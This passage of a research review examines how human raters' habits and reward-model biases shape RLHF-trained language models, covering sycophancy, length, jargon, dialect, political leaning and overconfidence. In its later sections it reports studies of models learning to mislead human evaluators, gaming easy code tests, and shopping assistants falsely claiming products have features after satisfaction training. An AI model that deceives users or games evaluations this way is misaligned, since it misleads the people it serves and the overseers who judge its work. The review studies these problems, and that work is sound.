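Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of perceived quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models differ in size, developer and training data, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores. It does suggest that an answer can score highly without sounding especially assertive.

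Length can sway raters as well as confidence. People in the same study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Lambert also lists formatting habits and the opening words of an answer, which can disproportionately affect the choice. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct during training than sycophancy, which comes from human tendencies that developers may not think to mention in their labeling instructions. Researchers audit released preference datasets to look for such habits on a larger scale.

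### Why the remedy depends on the fault

A simple extension of the Bradley-Terry formula shows how the three faults interact. Suppose a confident false answer competes with a cautious true one. Raters notice the error with probability q. Confident wording adds a to the false answer's score, and an error that the rater notices subtracts w. The false answer then wins with probability

P(false answer wins) = (1 − q) σ(a) + q σ(a − w)

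Let q be 0.2, close to the ratio of the crowd's error rate to the authors' for ordinary answers. The values a = 0.5 and w = 2 are invented for illustration.

| Change | False answer wins |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Raters notice half of the errors | 40% |
| Raters give each noticed error twice the weight | 50% |
| Raters have no taste for confident wording | 42% |

Telling raters to take accuracy more seriously achieves little here, because they can only penalize the errors they notice. Even if raters always rejected an answer when they noticed an error in it, the false answer would still win about half the time. The weight matters much more once raters notice most errors. With q at 0.9, doubling w cuts the false answer's win rate from 23% to 9%.

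Developers can partly control that weight. The instructions for labeling InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness first, so a labeler could have spotted an error and still followed the instructions by choosing the answer that contained it.

The tone experiment suggests that confident wording also lowers q. At q = 0.09, the crowd's rate for assertive answers, the false answer wins 58% of the time. Balancing the tone of the answers would therefore address both raters' preference for confident wording and their tendency to miss errors in it. Training that makes a policy more convincing could have the opposite effect.

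### Helping raters find errors

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how well crowdworkers judge facts when they have no other task. They could search the web while judging the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. On 1,918 sentences, the crowdworkers' individual judgments matched labels from higher-quality human raters 75.1% of the time. Taking the most common judgment from an average of 5.5 crowdworkers per sentence increased this to 80.6%.

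That is a small gain. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tend to get the same sentences wrong, so hiring more of them would leave many errors uncorrected.

An AI fact-checker that searched the web was more accurate, at 87.7%. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and used agreement among the runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%. Using the crowd's verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

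Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of AI help, each with a separate group of raters, and compared them with an unaided group. Only one form significantly improved average accuracy on the 280 hard sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It gave raters search results and passages quoted from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the judgments of raters who had this help brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

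Showing raters the AI's verdict with its reasoning and evidence had larger effects, both good and bad. When the verdict was right, these raters were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Showing only quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Presenting opposing AI arguments as a debate made no significant difference in either case.

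Assistance also stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Some of the improvement may reflect which participants came back, since Jain and colleagues compared groups drawn from the pool and did not follow the same individuals. Every group could search the web, so the experiments don't measure how much search contributes. People supplied the reference labels, so any error they missed would count as accurate.

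Specialists also have difficulty checking claims. For *DeepFact* (2026), researchers recruited people with PhD-level expertise to check high-stakes claims from deep research reports, which are long documents written by AI research agents. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these were unsupported claims that the researchers had created by altering real sentences. The test mainly measures how often unassisted specialists catch errors. *DeepFact* presents the results under the heading "The Unreliability of Expert Verification", but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than those models make.

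Developers could also use AI annotators to compare answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI annotators with fact-checking tools agreed with its reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. It suggests that time limits and fatigue may have caused the human errors, but does not test either explanation. An AI annotator with tools may find more errors than a person, but its labels would still depend on how it is told to weigh accuracy against other qualities.

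### Ratings without a settled preference

Some labels may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They found similar behavior in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as reflecting no real preference and 14 as reflecting a preference that the rater had constructed on the spot.

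Ghafouri and colleagues studied the consequences of inconsistent rating in a second dataset, PluriHarms, whose raters scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. In simulated panels of five, filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency therefore made the labels more lenient, so averaging would not cancel it out.

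The measure of inconsistency is open to question. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so the measure would classify someone who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones as less consistent than someone who rates every self-harm prompt at 100. Some reversals would also occur whenever panels come from a subset whose average differs from that of the whole group. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 reversals when panels came only from consistent raters and 11 when they came only from inconsistent ones. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

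These are judgments of harm, where people can reasonably disagree, so the 18.6% figure can't be carried over to judgments of fact. Consistency is also a poor test of factual accuracy. A rater who believes a confidently worded false date on Monday will probably believe it again on Friday, so a filter for consistency would keep that rater's labels. Repeated questions are more useful for finding comparisons that raters have no basis for deciding, and an "unsure" option would let them say so.

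### A hypothesis about raters under strain

A rater's preferences might also change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters who spend a long time with distressing material could come to favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation over answers that move on to advice. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in this state, and being in it raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the average probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the validating answer.

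Training could amplify this shift just as it amplifies a preference for agreement. At β = 0.1, a policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the validating one 77% of the time after training. These numbers are illustrative. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers classify harmful material, and little of it comes from preference ranking.

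The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and how strongly each answer validates the user's feelings. If rater strain causes this validation, it should be concentrated in answers to distressed users, whereas a general training effect toward warmth would appear across all topics. A planned pilot comparing three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B could show whether the measurements work, but not whether rater strain caused any pattern they detect, particularly since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training.

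The most direct prediction is that raters will prefer validating answers more strongly the more distressing content they have seen. Testing this requires the work histories of individual raters, which AI companies and their contractors do not publish. Researchers could instead have people judge the same answers under neutral and stressful conditions, though deliberately distressing participants would require ethical review.

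## Audits of preference datasets and reward models

A rater's habit can affect a trained model only if it shows up in the preference data and the reward model learns it. Researchers check the data by comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. They check the reward model by having it score pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. These audits have found several of the habits seen in raters, along with biases that raters probably did not introduce.

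### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, audited 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. Each feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. A regression then estimated the weights α that best predicted the raters' choices:

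P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

An answer that has a feature with a weight of 0.24 is preferred to an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time. The largest single-feature effects were about this size. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. By the covariance theorem, a six-point advantage for agreement would be enough to raise the share of answers that agree with the user from 30% to 83% at β = 0.1.

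The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, nearly matching a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. But it can't fully separate agreement from quality, because users are often right, and an answer that matches a correct belief is also accurate. The regression weighted truthfulness separately, but GPT-4 labeled which answers were truthful, so any accuracy GPT-4 missed could show up as an effect of agreement.

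To test cases in which the user was wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to score answers that endorsed or corrected each one. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the correction with an explanation, but less often on harder misconceptions.

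Each endorsement was the one a reward model ranked highest out of 4,096 attempts, so these results apply to unusually persuasive errors. The 95% figure is also partly due to the endorsements being more detailed, since the bare corrections gave no reasons.

### Answers that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) altered answers one feature at a time to separate features that normally occur together. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, then rewrote the new version to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites keeps side effects of rewriting from distorting the result. In one example about exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis".

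Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the choices of four open reward models with the majority vote of three people, using 100 questions for each feature. The reward models favored the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The extra words added little because the rewriting prompt asked only for more length. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study also stopped preferring longer answers once the answers became repetitive, but these reward models often kept rewarding length.

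The gap was similar for jargon, at 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people. The reward models also favored vague answers far more often than people did, about 61% of the time, although three of the researchers made the human judgments for this feature. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so a model can strongly prefer a feature without departing from human judgment.

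Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this miscalibration, a term that usually refers to a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. The paper's agreement statistics imply that all three raters made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing between two answers at random would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less if they could also declare a tie, as these raters could. Even a perfect reward model would therefore often disagree with the majority on these pairs.

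On sycophancy, people chose the flattering answer about half the time and reward models slightly less often, yet the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. A high disagreement rate therefore does not show that reward models and people differ in their overall preference for flattery.

The altered answers mostly added praise and validation, such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and did not endorse a false belief, so this finding is compatible with that of Sharma and colleagues. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy and notes that this research does not evaluate whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

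When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI ones could therefore strengthen the bias toward flattery.

### From training pairs to reward models, and a repair

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They argue that reward models turn such modest imbalances into shortcuts. On the altered answers, the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

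The evidence for amplification is weaker for some features than for others. The reward models did not amplify the preference for jargon, since their figure of 47.5% is below the 54.4% in the training pairs. In ordinary answers, technical language may accompany real expertise, which would make it a useful sign of quality except when jargon is added without that expertise. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training pairs and the altered pairs. The training pairs therefore don't readily explain why the reward models favored length and vagueness so much more than people did.

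To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and added the feature to the rejected answer. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature so that the models would not favor a worse answer for having the feature. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the human and model preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

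| Feature | Change in how often reward models favor it, in points | Change in disagreement with people, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not favored more than people did before the repair. The repair lowers the score whether or not it was too high, so developers need human judgments to decide which features to correct.

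### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether a reward model's score depends on the confidence stated in an answer. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. The prompt explained the scale. They compared the scores for two copies of the same answer that differed only in this number.

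In their main test, Leng and colleagues examined a conventional reward model and a DPO model used as a reward model. Both consistently favored the copy of an answer that had high confidence. This is reasonable for correct answers, which ought to come with high confidence, but the models did the same for answers that RewardBench marks as the worse of a pair. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the models ranked the worse one first much more often.

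Raters' preference for assertive prose is a possible but unproven cause. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so raters had almost never judged answers that included them. The reward models must have generalized from something else, perhaps confident wording in the preference data or associations from pre-training.

### Dialect

Reward models can also misjudge answers because of the variety of English used. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, with what they call White Mainstream English. They translated 1,843 RewardBench examples into African American Language, using rules that its speakers had checked, and tested 17 reward models on both versions.

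All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated examples at picking the answer that RewardBench marks as better. Accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in the original version, but when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it scored an answer that supplied a code higher.

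Every reward model scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than its translation into African American Language, often by a wide margin. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, however, six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. People rated the output of one set of translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so awkward phrasing could explain some of the translations' lower scores. The comparison of human-written texts is also limited, because they came mostly from social media and had no prompt for the reward models to judge them against.

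The reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the user wrote in African American Language. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English.

### Political leaning after training on facts

A reward model trained on facts instead of preferences can still have unintended leanings. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should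 decide.

Three existing reward models trained on human preferences gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. To find out whether this came from subjective preferences, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They trained Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters separately on four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), FEVER (based on Wikipedia), SciQ (science questions), and a set of simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, left-leaning statements still received higher average scores. The gap usually grew with model size.

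Political content remaining in the training data is an unlikely explanation. Fulay and colleagues searched for such content by keyword, checked the results manually, and removed what they found before training. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. A second search with GPT-3.5 also found very little.

Style could matter if, for example, false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negative words. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the language-model-written facts, its political lean resembled that of the Pythia models, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs.

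The paired statements might also differ in accuracy. Many are opinions about what a government should do, which are neither true nor false, but others are factual claims. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market. If one side's factual claims were better supported on average, a reward for truth ought to favor that side. Fulay and colleagues did not test the statements for accuracy, so the gap in scores alone doesn't show that the reward models made an error.

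The reward models trained on facts leaned furthest left on labor unions but favored the right-leaning position on the death penalty and taxation. People disagree about unions and the death penalty largely because of their values, so accuracy does not fully explain these leanings. Pythia might have learned to associate political positions with factual-sounding language during pre-training, but this experiment did not test that.

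These reward models scored statements without looking anything up. A factuality score like FActScore, which compares each claim with a reference text, depends less on such associations, although the checking model could still apply them when the evidence is unclear.

### Values inherited from pre-training

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that a reward model keeps some leanings of the language model it is built on. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom".

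Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. This difference held across 54 versions of the question. It also appeared in the probabilities that the pre-trained Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words, before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Across runs with different amounts of data, the two came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a reward model built on Qwen, a third family, remained different from both. More labels therefore reduce this kind of bias, but not a bias that the raters share.

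The finding makes pre-training a more plausible source of the political leaning that Fulay and colleagues measured. But Christian and colleagues studied mainly one-word answers about broad values, and neither study measured political leaning before and after reward-model training. Auditors who find a bias in a reward model should test reward models built on other language models before attributing the bias to the raters.

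### From a biased reward to a biased policy

A policy does not always show its reward model's bias. Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the Claude 2 reward model in two ways. With best-of-N sampling, using up to 32 samples, the answers were less likely to adopt a user's mistaken suggestion or repeat a user's errors. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' errors and to praise work that the user liked. The two tests used different starting models and prompts, and by the covariance theorem such differences can change a reward's effect.

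Even where selecting answers with the reward model reduced sycophancy, it gave up some accuracy. Sharma and colleagues made a second version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers than the original did. In a harder test, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the original reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers to each of the most difficult misconceptions. About 75% of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth.

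Leng and colleagues' training runs show how much the prompts matter. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, on six test sets, each with two ways of prompting. They write that ordinary training with proximal policy optimization made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B the error fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, mostly because more answers were correct. On math problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model's stated confidence had always been 100%, the errors would have been 0.45 before training and 0.26 after, so its stated confidence stayed near 100%.

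Those training prompts contained no request for a confidence score. When Leng and colleagues added one to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, calibration error was higher after training than before in nine of the 12 comparisons. The reward model had the same bias in both runs, but it harmed calibration more when the policy could earn reward by stating high confidence. The contrast was weaker for Mistral 7B, where training without the added requests also slightly raised the error on five of the six tests with direct answers.

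Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. They fine-tuned the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Alternatively, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average r)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward of an answer that scores 1 above the running average and subtracts 0.8 from one that scores 1 below it. After ordinary training, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.17 when answering directly on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The first method reduced this to 0.12 and the second to 0.05, and both slightly raised accuracy. Both methods use human preference or the reward as a substitute for correctness, so a false answer that raters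 like would still receive a higher reward when stated with certainty.

A biased policy is also not proof that a biased reward caused the problem. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from pre-training through SFT and preference training to release. Models with only pre-training rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training sometimes did. Some of those further-trained models had completed SFT but not preference training, so preference labels cannot be the only cause.

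## What preference training does to helpfulness and accuracy in before-and-after tests

Developers train models on human preferences because people like the resulting answers better, so any loss of accuracy has to be weighed against that benefit. Researchers can measure both by testing a model before and after training. Some also test it between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. Any change already present at that point cannot come from optimizing a reward model.

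### InstructGPT's gains and costs

Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when given an introductory text with examples, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

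Reinforcement learning produced much of this gain. The largest SFT model, trained only on labelers' written answers, lost to InstructGPT in about 73% of comparisons. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The main test prompts came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

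InstructGPT was also more accurate by most measures. In tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures compare the start and end of training, so they don't show how much each stage contributed. On TruthfulQA, people judged the models' free-form answers. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT's answers were truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's, although in their results they call the improvement small but significant.

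The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, was an exception and did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. Labelers still preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger, so a large gain in preference can come with a small loss of truthfulness.

Training also made the models better at following a request for caution. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the InstructGPT models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently.

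Reinforcement learning partly reversed SFT's effect on toxicity. When people rated how models continued potentially offensive text, the SFT model was the least toxic, but its continuations fitted the text worst and people liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest it may have been writing very short or broken responses. A model can therefore score well on avoiding harm partly because it says little, just as a one-sentence biography can have perfect factual precision.

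Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, including two reading comprehension tests and one French-to-English translation test. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement-learning stage, which left labelers' preferences almost unchanged. The model still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and the two reading tests. Raising the KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

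### A learned habit of hedging

Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study favored assertive answers, but InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that no one could accurately predict the result, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Labelers may therefore have favored hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned the same preference.

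InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories from unnamed experts before adding that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this tendency to having too few training prompts with false premises. The answer was misleading even though it was hedged, so preferring cautious wording cannot replace checking the facts.

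### Four open models tested at each stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether general-purpose preference data makes models more trustworthy. They used Llama 7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their training data came from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train each model to imitate about 100,000 preferred answers. They then applied proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) separately to the SFT model, and tested the models at every stage.

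| Test | Average change from start to finish | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down 25% | SFT |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | SFT |
| Failure to recognize wrongdoing | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Revealing private information | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Little change | SFT raised it slightly, then PPO and DPO lowered it |

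The 25% and 150% figures appear to be relative changes, like the 31% improvement in recognizing wrongdoing that Li and colleagues report. A 25% drop would take a model from 40% accuracy to 30%, for example. Agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40% of statements to more than 80%.

SFT caused most of the damage to truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping, so the reward model cannot be the main cause. Raters still had some influence on SFT, because their choices determined which answers the model imitated, but a preferred answer may only be the better of two poor ones. Li and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on the training data and found that 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains a model to copy the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO then train it on the difference between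 the two groups, which reduces toxicity.

The same process could explain the loss of truthfulness if the preferred answers contained false statements, but Li and colleagues did not check those answers for accuracy. SFT may also increase false claims by training a model to state facts it doesn't know. Testing this requires controlled fine-tuning experiments.

Privacy followed a different pattern, with most of the increase in disclosure coming from PPO and DPO. In this test, a user might give the model several people's phone numbers and later ask for one, despite an instruction to keep them private. The increase is the clearest case in Li and colleagues' results of preference optimization itself causing harm. They think preference data about helpfulness makes models more inclined to comply with the latest request.

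### Weak points in the tests

The stereotype test asks whether the model agrees, yes or no, with a statement such as a generalization about an ethnic group, so any tendency to say yes counts as bias. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models sycophantic, and so more willing to agree with a user's claims.

A tendency to say yes would also have improved the score for recognizing wrongdoing. In that test, the models judge whether each of 983 actions is morally wrong, and the right answer is always yes. A model that had learned only to say yes more often would agree with more stereotypes and miss less wrongdoing, with no change in its moral judgment. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two results changed by different amounts. After training, agreement with the stereotypes rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, while recognition of wrong actions rose from about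 43% to about 61%. Adding harmless actions and true statements to the tests would show how much of each change came from saying yes indiscriminately.

The TruthfulQA result depends on the format of the test. Li and colleagues gave the models four or five possible answers and asked them to repeat the correct one. Small models can fail at this for reasons unrelated to truth. When asked whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, one model wrote the number of the correct option followed by the wording of a false one. Before training, the models repeated one of the options 92% to 100% of the time, but Li and colleagues did not check this for the trained versions. InstructGPT's improvement on the same benchmark was instead measured by human judgments of freely written answers.

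The models tested were also small, and old by 2026. Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy in these respects. This is weak support, since a larger model could be equally untrustworthy before preference training but respond to it differently.

Li and colleagues estimated how much each training example influenced the changes, using an approximation that avoids retraining the model. In the largest Pythia model, a few examples accounted for most of the estimated influence of SFT on truthfulness. If the approximation is reliable, developers might avoid much of the loss of truthfulness by removing those examples.

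### How well people can judge the answers

Preference training could also make a model's errors harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's work before and after training.

In the question-answering task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO against two reward models, one task-specific and one general. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one on preferences that users expressed on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. In the programming task, they rewarded a coding model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests that people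 tend to write.

Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering then judged the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which version of the model had produced each answer or program.

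| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Rise in approval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate was above 50%, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one, so they had not become careless.

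Much of this effect may come from Wen and colleagues' training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward models scored each argument without access to the passage. The scores could therefore reflect how plausible an argument sounded, but not whether the passage supported it. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. GPT-4o judged this shortened version insufficient to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases.

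Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to shortening the policy's passages and hiding them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, Llama 3.1 did not become less accurate as its reward rose, so the original decline also depended on something other than the shortened passages.

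Wen's group told Chandna and colleagues that the missing context was intentional, because human evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention this. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the task-specific reward. In the programming experiment, they found that length limits had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

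The human error rates are still real measurements, but they come from a model that usually could not find the right answer and whose training gave it little incentive to do so. They are weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where the model is normally given the text it is asked about. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on users' own feedback has had this effect in deployed products.

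### Satisfying a shopper who cannot check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models as shopping assistants. A user asks about a feature, such as 5G support, but can see only the product's price. The assistant's information may confirm the feature, rule it out, or not mention it. An earlier study by the same lead author had fine-tuned a version of each model to raise users' immediate satisfaction. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B.

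| Assistant's information | Claimed the product has the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

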